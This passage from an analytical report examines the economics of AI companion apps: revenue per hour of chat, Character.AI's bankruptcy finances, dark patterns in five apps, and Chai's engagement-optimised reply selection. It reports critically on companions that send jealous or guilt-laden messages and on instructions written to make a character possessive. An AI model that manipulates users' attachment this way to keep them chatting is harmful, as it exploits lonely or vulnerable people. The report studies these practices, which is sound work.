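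Even if loot boxes create no new gamblers, the correlation raises the concern that a company selling them may earn much of its money from people who can't easily stop. Zagal and colleagues left gambling off their list of dark patterns because a gambler has presumably made an informed decision. That reasoning is weaker when the player is fourteen or the company hasn't published the box's odds.

Research on playing time is more reassuring. Rauan cites a 2021 study by Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski in which people who played more reported somewhat higher wellbeing, and in 2022 Vuorre and other colleagues found that playing time had little effect on wellbeing. These findings count against the idea that an extra hour of play is harmful in itself. But hours are a poor measure of exposure to the techniques in this section. One person might play ten hours a week in a game with no purchases, while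 another plays ten hours in a game where they buy loot boxes they can't afford. A small group could also be badly affected even if the average effect is near zero.

Defenders of free-to-play games argue that most players enjoy them and never pay. It's true that most never pay. In the game that Ascarza and colleagues studied, only 4.1% of players who stayed for more than four weeks spent money in that time. The rest got a month or more of entertainment in exchange for watching ads. Only 9% of new players were still playing on the 28th day, so the game's timers, gates and boosters can't have a very strong hold on the average person. Hadan and colleagues also cite research suggesting that daily tasks make some players feel obliged to log in but give others a sense of accomplishment.

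This is a good defence of the typical player's experience, but it applies much less to the few players who supply most of the money in some games. A company could please 98% of its players and still depend on spending that the other 2% regret. To find out whether this happens, researchers would need to ask heavy spenders whether they regret their purchases and combine the answers with the companies' payment records.

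### From puzzle levels to conversation

A company can add timers, streaks, currencies and passes to almost any app that people open often, including chat apps. It can also borrow methods from games for predicting who is about to leave. Chen and colleagues suggest using their matchmaking system to connect friends on social networks or to pair students with tutors. A company that makes AI companions could use the same approach to decide which character to show a lonely user, or which of several replies to send.

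Companion apps can't use difficulty to prompt payment as easily as puzzle games can. A puzzle has a clear goal, so players know when they have failed and how much help would be worth to them. Most conversations have no such goal. The company can still set a daily message limit, and the puzzle trial suggests that users would be most likely to pay to get past it after an especially good conversation. But a message limit may cut users off from a character they think of as a friend, whereas a gate in a game only blocks new levels. That could make users much more willing to pay, or angry enough to leave.

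World of Warcraft slows players down because subscribers can exhaust the available content, and designers need months to produce more. A chatbot generates new content with every reply, so the company doesn't have to ration it to keep users subscribed, though they can still get bored.

The largest difference is that conversation can itself act as a progression device. A player can see a streak counter and learn to ignore it. A companion that says it missed the user yesterday gives them a similar reason to return every day, without showing a counter. Zagal and colleagues argue that a pattern stops being dark once players understand it well enough to consent to it. That understanding is harder to reach when the device looks like affection. An auditor can list a game's timers after an hour of play, but would have to compare replies across many conversations to find out whether a chatbot systematically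 discourages people from leaving.

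## What an extra hour of chat is worth to a companion company

An extra hour of chat adds noticeably to the company's computing bill, unlike an extra hour in a puzzle game. A user who talks all night and never pays can therefore lose the company money. Whether the company gains from longer chats depends on how it charges for them.

### What each kind of revenue depends on

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, runs the companion app Talkie, known in China as Xingye. The company's consumer products earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. The accounting policies in its draft prospectus for a Hong Kong listing show that these sources depend differently on time spent in the app. Subscribers pay in advance, and MiniMax records the fee evenly over the membership period, however much they chat. It records revenue from consumable virtual items when users consume them, and from most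 advertisements when someone views or clicks on them.

An extra hour of chat thus brings in no extra fee from a subscriber, but it might from a free user if it persuades them to subscribe. Character.AI's $9.99 monthly tier offers priority access at busy times, faster replies and voice calls with characters, according to *character ai*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. Heavy users have more reason to want all of these features.

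Message limits tie payment more closely to time. Suppose an app gives free users 50 messages a day. Those messages cost the company money and bring in none, but a user who tries to send a 51st sees an offer to subscribe. The limit also caps what the company can lose on someone who never pays. But if the subscription removes the limit, the company makes no further sale by keeping the new subscriber talking.

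How much an extra hour of chat adds to in-app purchases depends on what the company sells. If it sells message credits, revenue rises with every hour. An outfit for an animated companion sells once, and a longer chat only gives the user more occasions to want it. MiniMax spreads the revenue from lasting items over the time it expects the buyer to remain active, but an item brings in no more money if the buyer stays longer than expected.

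Advertising is usually the revenue most closely tied to time spent, but this depends on where the ads appear. HiWaifu plays a video ad whenever the user opens a chat, so five ten-minute visits bring in five times as much as one fifty-minute visit. Character.AI's early ads appeared in its social feed, so they made money from scrolling rather than conversation.

### A model of the extra hour

These sources of revenue fit into one equation for the monthly profit from a user who chats for h hours:

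Profit(h) = P × s(h) + b(h) + a × h − c × h

Here P is the monthly subscription price, s(h) is the chance that the user subscribes, b(h) is their expected spending on purchases, a is advertising revenue per hour, and c is inference cost per hour. Differentiating with respect to h gives the value of one more hour:

Profit′(h) = P × s′(h) + b′(h) + a − c

The term s′(h) is how much an extra hour raises the chance of subscribing, and b′(h) is how much it adds to purchases. The extra hour is profitable if the first three terms add up to more than c, and loses money if they add up to less.

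The table below uses invented numbers: a $10 subscription, an inference cost of 4 cents an hour, and ads that earn 1 cent each.

| User | Added subscription revenue | Added purchases | Added advertising | Added inference cost | Value of the extra hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free user who sees no ads and will never pay | 0¢ | 0¢ | 0¢ | 4¢ | −4¢ |
| Free user who sees four ads an hour | 0¢ | 0¢ | 4¢ | 4¢ | 0¢ |
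| Free user who hits a message limit and becomes 1 percentage point likelier to subscribe | 10¢ | 0¢ | 0¢ | 4¢ | +6¢ |
| Free user who buys 50¢ of message credits for the hour | 0¢ | 50¢ | 0¢ | 4¢ | +46¢ |
| Subscriber who sees no ads | 0¢ | 0¢ | 0¢ | 4¢ | −4¢ |

Without ads or purchases, an extra hour of chat covers its cost if it raises the chance of subscribing by 0.4 percentage points, or four more subscribers for every 1,000 users. As with games, the company can't determine the actual increase from a correlation between use and payment. It would need an experiment that lengthened some users' chats and not others'.

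In the model, every hour also costs the company the same amount. In practice, a voice call usually costs more than text, and a reply late in a long conversation can cost more than an early one because the chatbot has more text to process.

### Why a flat fee can reward light use

Once subscribers have paid for a month, a company should want them to chat less during it, as the last row of the table suggests. That may not hold over a longer period, because people who stop chatting tend to cancel.

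Let r be the chance that a subscriber renews each month. The average subscriber then pays for 1 / (1 − r) months, and their total value, a simple version of the lifetime value that game companies calculate, is:

V = (P − c × h) / (1 − r)

If r depends on h, one more hour of chat per month raises V when

r′(h) × V > c

A subscriber who pays $10 a month and has an 80% chance of renewing each month stays for five months on average. If they chat for 40 hours a month and each hour costs the company 4 cents, they are worth $42 over that time. An extra hour a month pays for itself if it raises the chance of renewal by just 0.1 percentage points. If the subscriber instead makes ten hours of voice calls a month at 50 cents an hour, they are worth $25, and the extra hour has to raise the chance of renewal by 2 points, which is a large effect for one hour.

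Gyms have long earned money from customers who pay a flat fee and rarely turn up. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) examined the records of 7,752 members of three American health clubs. Members with a monthly contract costing more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, paying over $17 a visit when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. People who cancelled had typically stopped going more than two months earlier. DellaVigna and Malmendier favor the explanation that members overestimated how often they would go and how promptly they would cancel.

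A companion subscription could earn money in the same way. The most profitable subscriber under a flat fee never cancels and hardly ever chats. Sending a notification to someone who has forgotten about the app could be a mistake, since it might remind them to cancel. But this logic is weaker for text chat than for gyms. If chat costs the company 4 cents an hour, a subscriber who chats for five hours leaves it $9.80 of a $10 fee, and one who chats for fifty hours leaves it $8. The company would probably accept spending the extra $1.80 if heavy use made cancellation even slightly less likely.

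### Attachment as a reason to pay

A company that charges a flat fee benefits most directly from giving users a reason to keep paying, and that reason need not involve many hours of chat. Replika is the clearest example among companion apps. Reuters reported in March 2023 that Replika had 2 million users, including 250,000 paying subscribers. For $69.99 a year, a user could make the companion a romantic partner and have voice calls with it. If all 250,000 paid that price, Replika took in about $1.5 million a month, or 73 cents for each of its 2 million users.

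The paying share, 12.5%, is well above the under-5% share that Deepsee.io found across the category. The comparison is loose because the numbers came from the company and "users" can mean many things. Still, it makes sense that an app built around one lasting relationship would have a larger share of paying users than one where people browse millions of characters.

In August 2025, OpenAI unintentionally tested whether people would pay to keep a particular chatbot. When it launched GPT-5, it removed the older model GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, and some described it as losing a friend. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, but only for people on paid plans, which cost at least $20 a month. Sam Altman, its chief executive, acknowledged that some people seemed more attached to specific models than to earlier kinds of technology.

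Free users who had grown attached to GPT-4o now had a reason to subscribe that they hadn't had a week earlier. In the model, s rose while h stayed the same. This doesn't show that OpenAI had cultivated the attachment in order to sell it. The company had tried to retire GPT-4o, which it would have been unlikely to do with a known source of revenue, and companies often reserve extra models for paying customers to limit computing costs. Some of the people who wanted GPT-4o back used it for writing or work. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that 0.1% of users chose it on a given day. The revenue involved was probably small for OpenAI, but a companion app whose users mostly come for the relationship would find such revenue hard to ignore.

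### Character.AI's users stayed, but the money didn't follow

Time spent on a companion app does not automatically turn into revenue. Character.AI's users spent an average of 75 minutes a day on the platform, according to Sacra, yet the company filed for Chapter 11 on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 is the American bankruptcy process that lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale.

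Character.AI's chief executive, Colin Adams, described the company's finances in a court declaration. Koebler (2026) reported on the declaration for the news site 404 Media in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays the figures. The table converts these figures into amounts per monthly user.

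| Character.AI, per month | Company total | Per monthly user |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million | 69¢ |
| Computing, 2025 | $10.0 million | 50¢ |
| Computing, January–August 2026 | $7.0 million | 35¢ |
| Subscription revenue at its peak | $2.8 million | 14¢ |
| Revenue from all sources at its peak | $5.3 million | 27¢ |

The last column assumes 20 million monthly users throughout. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* gives that number for February 2025, and the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) put it at more than 20 million in a lawsuit filed the following January. The computing figures may include training and experiments as well as replies to users.

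Even in its best month, Character.AI took in about half of its average monthly spending on computing in 2025, and about three quarters of the 2026 average. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reports that monthly revenue "exceeded" $5.3 million, whereas Bot Mutiny gives that figure as the peak.

Revenue of $2.8 million a month corresponds to about 280,000 subscribers at $9.99 each, or 1.4% of monthly users. If the $2.8 million is what remained after app stores took a 30% commission, the number rises to 400,000, or 2%. Either way, at least 98% of users were chatting at the company's expense unless they saw ads or bought something else.

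If we also assume that a third of monthly users open the app on an average day and chat for 75 minutes each, the average monthly user chats for 12.5 hours a month. Computing would then have cost about 4 cents an hour in 2025, and peak revenue would have been about 2 cents an hour. If everyone used the app every day, both amounts would be a third as large. The average hour would lose money in either case, because revenue and cost are divided by the same number of hours.

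An extra hour can be worth more or less than the average hour. The tenth hour of a new user's month might bring them close to subscribing, while the hundredth hour of someone who has ignored the offer for two years almost certainly won't. Character.AI could have lost money on the average hour and still had good reason to want more hours from some people.

The company responded by introducing in-app advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. Subscriptions never brought in more than $2.8 million a month, so in the month when total revenue reached $5.3 million, at least $2.5 million must have come from other sources. The company had relied on a flat fee, but it was now earning perhaps half its revenue in ways that can grow with use. It also cut costs by moving to cheaper processors and by adapting open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to run, instead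 of building its own.

Each of these changes made an extra hour of chat either more valuable to Character.AI or less costly. They are evidence that the company had a growing incentive to keep people chatting, but not that anyone there acted on it by changing what the characters said.

Costs other than computing also contributed to the company's losses, which were running at $8–9 million a month in August 2026. That year it spent an average of $7.0 million a month on computing and about $2.5 million on salaries and benefits, a total of $9.5 million. If August revenue was near its peak, the company must have been spending roughly another $4–5 million a month on other things, or less if revenue had fallen.

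Legal bills were among them. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that several families had sued, alleging that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". But according to Koebler, the filings describe a business that would have been unsustainable even without the legal trouble. If long conversations with vulnerable users make lawsuits more likely, the model should also include expected legal costs, which would work like a higher c.

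The sale put a price on this engagement. According to the company's own announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a buyer called Smirks and Pangs won the platform, including the brand, the apps and the AI models, with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. A court hearing on both sales is due on December 7 and 8, 2026, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

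The winning bid for the platform is about six months of revenue at the peak rate, or $1.60 per monthly user. Investors had valued the whole company at $1 billion in 2023. The sale excludes the accounts of users under 18, so the price per transferred user is somewhat higher. Bankruptcy auctions also rarely fetch good prices. Even so, bidders evidently didn't think an audience with a habit of long daily chats was worth much on its own.

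People do pay for companion apps, which took in $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, PYMNTS reports, more than twelve times as much as in the same quarter of 2023. Character.AI's best month would have been roughly a tenth of the category's monthly average, though some of its revenue may have come through its website.

### MiniMax's consumer products

MiniMax's accounts show that it is closer to covering its costs. Its products averaged 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, up from 3.1 million in 2023. Over those nine months, 1.77 million people paid for its consumer products, equal to 6.4% of the average monthly audience. The share paying in any one month was probably lower, because the nine-month total presumably includes people who paid only once.

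In 2023, the direct cost of providing MiniMax's services was 124.7% of revenue. Inference made up more than 90% of that cost, so the company spent at least $1.12 on inference for every dollar of revenue. By the first nine months of 2025, the direct cost had fallen to 76.7% of revenue. These figures exclude the far larger sums that MiniMax spends on developing models.

None of these figures are for Talkie alone. The totals for consumer products also include Hailuo AI, a video generator whose revenue doesn't come from companionship, and the cost figures also cover MiniMax's sales to other businesses.

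MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that revenue from consumer products doubled from a year earlier, to $42.6 million. The company attributes the rise mainly to "higher user engagement" and a greater willingness to pay. Companies with companion apps rarely tell investors that engagement raised their revenue, but the statement is weak evidence about companionship because the announcement doesn't define engagement or separate its effect on Talkie, the companion app, from its effect on Hailuo.

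MiniMax also depends less on companions now. Consumer products supplied about 70% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 37% a year later. By August 2026 they supplied about 20% of its annualised revenue, according to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经's *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (2026). A company that earns most of its money from software developers can afford to run a companion app at a loss for a while, but Character.AI had no second business to cover such losses.

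### Cheaper computing changes the sign

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If that applied to companion chat, an hour that cost 4 cents would cost about 0.3 cents a year later.

Suppose an extra hour of chat brings in 2 cents from all sources, roughly Character.AI's average at its peak under the assumptions above. If that hour costs 4 cents to provide, the company loses 2 cents and would do better if the user logged off. If costs fall 13-fold a year, the hour breaks even after about three months and earns 1.7 cents after a year. The company then gains from a longer chat, even though the user's behaviour and the company's prices haven't changed.

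Actual bills have fallen much more slowly. Character.AI's monthly computing costs dropped by 28% between 2024 and 2025 and by another 30% in 2026. At a decline of 30% a year, the same hour would take about two years to break even. Epoch AI's estimate holds output quality fixed, whereas a companion company may spend its savings on a better model, longer memory or voice calls. People may also chat more as replies get faster. In the first half of 2026, MiniMax's direct costs more than tripled, growing almost as fast as its revenue, because it was serving much more demand.

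Inference costs are nonetheless falling. Yan Junjie, MiniMax's chief executive, told investors in August 2026 that the company's next model, M3.1, should cut them to about a third of what they were when its predecessor launched. As c, the cost of an hour of chat, approaches zero, the profit equation for chat becomes the same as the one for Candy Crush. A subscriber who talks for 100 hours a month costs $4 at today's assumed rate and would cost 31 cents after a 13-fold fall, so the company has little reason left to prefer subscribers who rarely chat.

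Cheaper computing could also reduce what companies can charge. Yan said MiniMax would pass savings on through lower prices, which he expected to bring in more users and more use. If rivals respond with unlimited free chat, fewer people will have a reason to subscribe, and companies will depend more on advertising and in-app purchases, which tend to earn more the longer people stay.

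## Game mechanics in companion apps

Several companion apps have built daily rewards, relationship levels and other game mechanics around the chat. These are features of the app, so researchers can study them by signing up and recording what appears on screen.

### An audit of five apps

Rauh and colleagues took this approach in their Dublin audit of five companion apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. From a list of more than 130 companion apps, they chose the five with the most users among those that focus on simulated relationships and let people customise a character.

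A researcher acted as a new user and followed a script in three rounds. In the first, they opened an account and made a character. In the second, they explored all the free features, including the settings and mini-games, and sent a few messages. In the third, they bought a little in-app currency and then a subscription, tried the features it unlocked, and went through the steps to cancel. They also stayed away for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications arrived. Two researchers independently marked up the recordings of each app from the second and third rounds, then met to compare notes.

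The annotators found 87 information-flow dark patterns, which hide, delay or distort something the user needs to know, such as a claim that a character has "infinite" memory. They also found 100 choice-architecture patterns, which skew or restrict the user's options. More than half of these were lopsided presentations, such as a large subscribe button next to a tiny X. Another 89 dark patterns fit neither category. The table shows each app's total across all three groups.

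| App | Relationship levels | Daily currency reward | Currency for turning on notifications | Dark patterns of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | Yes | Yes | No | 63 |
| Linky | Yes | Yes | Yes | 59 |
| HiWaifu | No | No | No | 53 |
| Paradot | Yes | Yes | Yes | 51 |
| Nomi | No | No | No | 50 |

The dark-pattern totals have little to do with how much an app resembles a game. Nomi has no levels, games or shop, but its total is close to Paradot's. Much of what the annotators marked was ordinary subscription selling, and 35 annotations were on subscription pages or in the apps' own ads for subscriptions. A fitness app might have just as many, but the audit didn't include other kinds of app, so it can't show that companion apps use more dark patterns than other apps do.

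The counts also depend on judgement. The annotators disagreed about 8 of the 100 choice-architecture patterns, mostly over when an attempt to sell or to hold attention becomes manipulative. The walk-throughs were too short to show what high relationship levels unlock or how the apps treat someone who has used them for a year. They date from November 2025, and companion apps change quickly. The five largest apps may also differ from the many smaller ones.

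### Levels, daily rewards and card draws

Replika, Linky and Paradot each track the user's relationship with a character as a level. Certain actions raise the level, and higher levels unlock features such as greater "intimacy". In Paradot, the user earns relationship points toward the next level.

A language model can write an affectionate reply on the first day as easily as on the hundredth, so a company that makes users earn intimacy is holding back something it could provide immediately. In the audit, Rauh and colleagues found that characters across the apps tended to profess a connection with the user very soon after the first exchange. A user could therefore be at the lowest relationship level with a character that already talks as if they were close, which weakens any defense of the levels on the grounds that closeness should develop gradually.

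The same three apps give users in-app currency the first time they open the app each day. Linky put this reward on its subscription screen, so users who collected it were likely to see the subscription options every day. Linky and Paradot also give a one-time currency reward to users who turn on notifications, which lets the companies reach them every day until they turn them off.

Linky borrows most heavily from gambling. Its users can play slot machines and spend in-app currency to draw random cards of varying rarity, a form of loot box. It also has leaderboards that rank users by how much they use various features. Linky, Paradot and HiWaifu reward people who create characters for others to chat with, and give larger rewards for popular ones. None of these mechanics depends on a user's attachment to a particular character, and most would work equally well in a puzzle game.

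Replika's payment screens do draw on that attachment. The companion's avatar appears in the background when the app offers a subscription, and it acts pleased when the user buys something for it. The annotators disagreed on whether a similar device, a character's thank-you message after a purchase, was a dark pattern. The message resembles a shop assistant's thanks, except that users may confide in the character every night.

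### From sign-up to the first request for payment

Suppose a man installs Paradot on a Sunday evening. Rauh and colleagues recorded each feature described here in the app, but the order and timing are invented.

The user starts by creating a character, as in a role-playing game. He can look through her profile, which lists her job, home city and likes. He has put some effort into her before he knows what anything costs.

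A user and his AI companion chat for a while, and the app tells him that their relationship has reached a new level. This is progression, although the app doesn't explain what he did to earn it. It then offers him in-app currency for turning on notifications and trying other features, much as a game gives new players small tasks to show them around. On Monday he gets more currency just for opening the app, which is a daily reward.

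The companion app Paradot tells a user that his character is forming memories. When he taps to read them, he gets a pitch to upgrade. This is a gate, like the one at level 40 in the puzzle game that Ascarza and colleagues studied. The puzzle player knows that another level lies behind the gate, while the Paradot user has just learned that his companion remembers things about him and must pay to find out what they are.

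All five apps in the audit told users that a feature cost money only after they tried to use it. The delay matters more when the feature concerns the relationship, because by then users have a reason to pay: they are curious about the character.

### Ani's affection score

Elon Musk's company xAI added game mechanics to its general-purpose chatbot, Grok, in July 2025, when it introduced companions including Ani, a flirtatious young woman drawn in anime style. Desmarais (2025), in *Elon Musk’s Grok releases two new ‘AI companions,’ including an anime girlfriend*, describes an "affection system" in which the user's choices in conversation affect whether Ani blushes or sends a heart.

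Conger reports in *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions* that users who progress through levels of conversation with the AI companion Ani unlock more sexual content, such as the ability to undress her to her lingerie. According to online guides that Conger cites, users earn points for chatting at length, sharing their hopes and dreams, and remembering earlier topics. If the guides are right, Ani's system rewards personal disclosures, which tend to make people feel close to someone, rather than skill, as a puzzle game does.

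Testers for Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) used Grok between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that users could raise their relationship level with a companion by spending time talking to it or by doing things it "likes", and that keeping up a streak unlocked clothes for it. Full access to the companions required a paid plan.

Evidence from inside xAI suggests the company wanted long conversations. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* that, according to two people, Musk promoted "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spent talking to the chatbot, in meeting after meeting. The reporters also obtained the companions' instructions from the source code of Grok's website. The instructions told one companion, Ani, to be extremely jealous and to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION", and told another to offer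 a question or a story if the conversation stalled.

xAI's leadership cared about time spent, and the company wrote instructions likely to increase it. These facts support two steps in the argument that revenue leads to harm, but they don't establish that subscription revenue was the motive. Grok lagged far behind ChatGPT, and xAI could have wanted more use to catch up or impress investors, even if the extra hours brought in no money.

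*X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that xAI's companions drew less engagement than the company expected, which frustrated Musk. This suggests that levels, streaks and a jealous character don't guarantee that people will stay.

### Messages that users didn't ask for

Many games send a notification when the player's lives are full. A companion app can send one in the character's voice, so it looks like a text from a friend. In the Dublin audit, Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive. It was often unclear whether an AI character or another human user had written them. Turning the notifications off was difficult because the controls included at least four settings on two screens.

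Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots as young adults, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman was visiting her boyfriend when her Character.AI companion sent notifications asking where she was and why she was with someone else. Another participant suspected that her companion's unprompted messages were partly the platform's way of getting her to chat, but she still came to feel that he might need company more than she did. Unlike a game's accurate alert that a player's lives are full, these messages implied loneliness or jealousy, and they could still affect users who recognised their commercial purpose.

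Meta tested a more restrained version in 2025. Users can create their own chatbots with Meta's AI Studio, and Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* describes a project to make these bots follow up on earlier conversations. BusinessGhana's *Meta has found another way to keep you engaged* quotes a sample message in which a character called "The Maestro of Movie Magic" asks whether the user has discovered any new soundtracks. Meta confirmed the test. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025), the project aimed to bring users back and improve retention.

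The rules were strict compared with Linky's dozens of notifications. The Decoder reports that a bot could write first only to someone who had sent it at least five messages within 14 days, and could send only one follow-up. The five-message minimum protects people who have shown little interest, but it also makes commercial sense because those people would be the least likely to reply.

It is unclear whether Meta released the feature widely, but in October 2025 the company announced what Fortune (2025) called the first large-scale step toward making AI chats part of its core advertising business. Once chats help sell ads, a message that restarts a conversation can earn money even if the user never buys anything.

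### When the reward is the relationship

A quarrel gives a conversation a goal that the user can fail to reach, which conversations usually lack. A participant in Chen and Hiniker's study said that her AI boyfriend would angrily block her during arguments, and that she then had to work to win him back. Her app allowed a limited number of free messages a day. "But when you're arguing, you'll use up your limits really fast," she said, and then she had to pay for more. The limit interrupted her attempts to reconcile, much as running out of lives interrupts a player who has nearly beaten a level.

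This is one person's account, and it doesn't show that the company made the character quarrelsome to sell messages. But a quarrelsome character combined with a message limit is profitable even if the company didn't plan it.

Companions are also harder to replace than games. A player who reaches a gate can switch to a similar puzzle game, but a user who leaves a companion may lose months of shared history that a rival app's character won't know. The company can therefore charge for the user's attachment as well as for the app's features, even if a competitor offers the same features for less.

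Chen and Hiniker use the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for interface patterns that exploit people's impulse to build and tend relationships, so that users act in the product's interests rather than their own. Replika's avatar on the payment screen is a plausible example, but Linky's card draws are not, because they would tempt even a user who felt nothing for any character. Applying the definition requires judging what is in the user's interests, because someone who pays to continue a conversation may be glad they did.

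### The case that it is only play

Many of these mechanics are openly playful. Someone who buys furniture for a Replika avatar's room knows that it isn't real, and a relationship level is a visible number that users can ignore. This openness counts in the mechanics' favour under Zagal and colleagues' consent condition.

Some users value what they pay for. One participant in Chen and Hiniker's study thought his companion was worth $40 because talking to it about his family and his autism helped his mental health. Rauh and colleagues also analysed Google Play reviews of the five apps and found that human-like features came up more often in positive reviews than in negative ones. The complaints they found most easily were about crashes, poor memory and other technical faults. These reviews are only indirect evidence about game mechanics, since the researchers searched for comments on human-likeness,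 not on levels or daily rewards.

Alex Cardinell, the founder of Nomi, told Conger that users can withdraw consent "extremely safely by just closing the app". He was defending sexual conversations, and he has a business to protect, but his point also applies to game mechanics. It is less convincing for an app that keeps sending messages after the user closes it. Nomi became one of the five largest apps in the audit's category without levels or daily rewards, which suggests that companion apps can do without most of these mechanics.

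The defence depends on users knowing what they are playing and what it costs. Replika's furniture shop meets that standard fairly well, but Paradot's unexplained levels and the way it sells the companion's memories don't. Paradot could keep the levels and the paid memories but explain how the points work and show the price before telling users there is something to read.

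## Training chatbots to keep people talking

Levels, streaks and notifications don't change what a chatbot says, but a company can also use engagement data to change the chatbot's replies. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe how Chai Research did this on its companion app, Chai, where users talked to characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. The researchers wanted chatbots that "prioritize user engagement to enhance retention".

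### From users' behaviour to a chosen reply

Chai's chatbot was a version of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), further trained on novels. Training on ordinary dialogue had made it dull. Chai left this model unchanged and added a second one to choose among its replies.

The first step was to label old replies by what users did next. A reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages after it, so the last two replies of every conversation counted as not engaging. A second label marked a reply as bad if the user pressed the button for a different one. Labeling replies this way cost far less than paying people to judge them, and it produced far more data. According to Chai's engineering blog, the app sent over 70 million replies a day, and users asked for a new version of about 20% of them.

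Chai then trained GPT-2, a small language model, as a reward model on these labels. Given the last couple of hundred words of a conversation, including a candidate reply, it estimated the probability that the reply would earn a good label.

In the live app, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message. The reward model scored them, and the app sent the one with the highest score.

Suppose a user writes that work was awful and that they should get to bed. The replies and scores below are invented.

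| Candidate reply | Estimated chance that the user keeps chatting and doesn't ask for a new reply |
|---|---|
| "Sleep well. I hope tomorrow is easier." | 25% |
| "Work can be hard." | 40% |
| "You're leaving already? I waited all day for you." | 68% |
| "Was it your manager again? What did she say this time?" | 72% |

The app sends the question about the manager. If the chatbot hadn't happened to write that question, the app would have sent the guilt trip. The scores don't distinguish a user who stays out of interest from one who stays out of guilt. The first reply may well be the kindest to a tired person, but it scores lowest because replies like it usually come at the end of a conversation, where Chai's rule marks them as failures even if the user left satisfied.

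Choosing among candidates can also make a rare kind of reply common. If 5% of the chatbot's candidates are clingy, and a clingy candidate always wins, the share of clingy replies that users receive is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

With sixteen candidates it would be 56%. The chatbot's parameters are the same in both cases. This calculation shows what the method could do. Establishing how often Chai's characters try to keep users from leaving would require an audit of real farewells.

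### Longer chats and more returning users

Irvine and colleagues measured engagement mainly by mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends in a session. If three sessions contain 4, 10 and 19 user messages, the mean conversation length is 11.

A/B tests compared the chatbot with and without the reward model. The tests of conversation length followed new and existing users for about twelve hours. The retention tests followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days. The reward model raised mean conversation length by up to 70% and day-30 retention by just over 30%. These gains are relative, so a day-30 retention rate of 10% would rise to about 13%.

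The paper's summary attributes the higher retention to the longer conversations, but the two figures come from different tests. One month-long test measured both outcomes for reward models trained to predict different things.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
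| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points. Even so, the reward model that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention, while avoiding replies that users rejected brought many more people back and barely lengthened their chats. Much of the gain in retention in this test therefore probably came from serving users better. That may not be true of current chatbots. When users reject a fifth of all replies, a company can improve retention a great deal by removing the bad ones, but a better model produces fewer bad replies to remove.

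Users' star ratings were less useful. Users gave the top score of four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, and a reward model trained to predict that score hardly changed conversation length. More data did help, with each tenfold increase in labelled replies adding about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length. An app with many users can therefore train a better reward model than a small rival can.

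Writing four candidate replies takes about four times as much computing as writing one. Sixteen candidates lengthened conversations further, but Chai kept to four because of the cost and the delay. (In another test, an extra second of waiting shortened conversations by 3%.) Chai was therefore paying more per reply to send more replies, which makes commercial sense only if it expected the extra use or retention to be worth the money.

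On its blog, Chai calls retention its "north star metric" and describes conversation length as an approximation that is easier to measure. In 2023, Chai therefore tracked engagement and used it to shape its chatbots' replies, which are the second and third claims in the chain from revenue to harm. The tests measured neither sycophancy nor wellbeing, so they don't show whether users benefited.

### What Chai has published since

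Chai soon found a way to raise engagement while cutting costs. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) picked one of three small models at random to write each reply in a conversation. In thirty days of tests on Chai's users, this blend beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5 on retention and engagement, using about a twentieth of the computing. Lu and colleagues treat time spent as a measure of quality because they reason that good conversations keep users for longer, but more time spent doesn't necessarily mean better conversations.

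In later announcements, Chai describes training the chatbot itself. In a press release, Chai (2025) credits training on human preferences with more engaging conversations and better day-30 retention. On its *AI Post Training* page, the company reports sustained reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that makes high-scoring replies more likely, on DeepSeek V4 Pro. That model has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than 250 times as many as GPT-J. On its *Applied Research* page, Chai writes that only better AI produces "an increase in metrics such as monetization and engagement".

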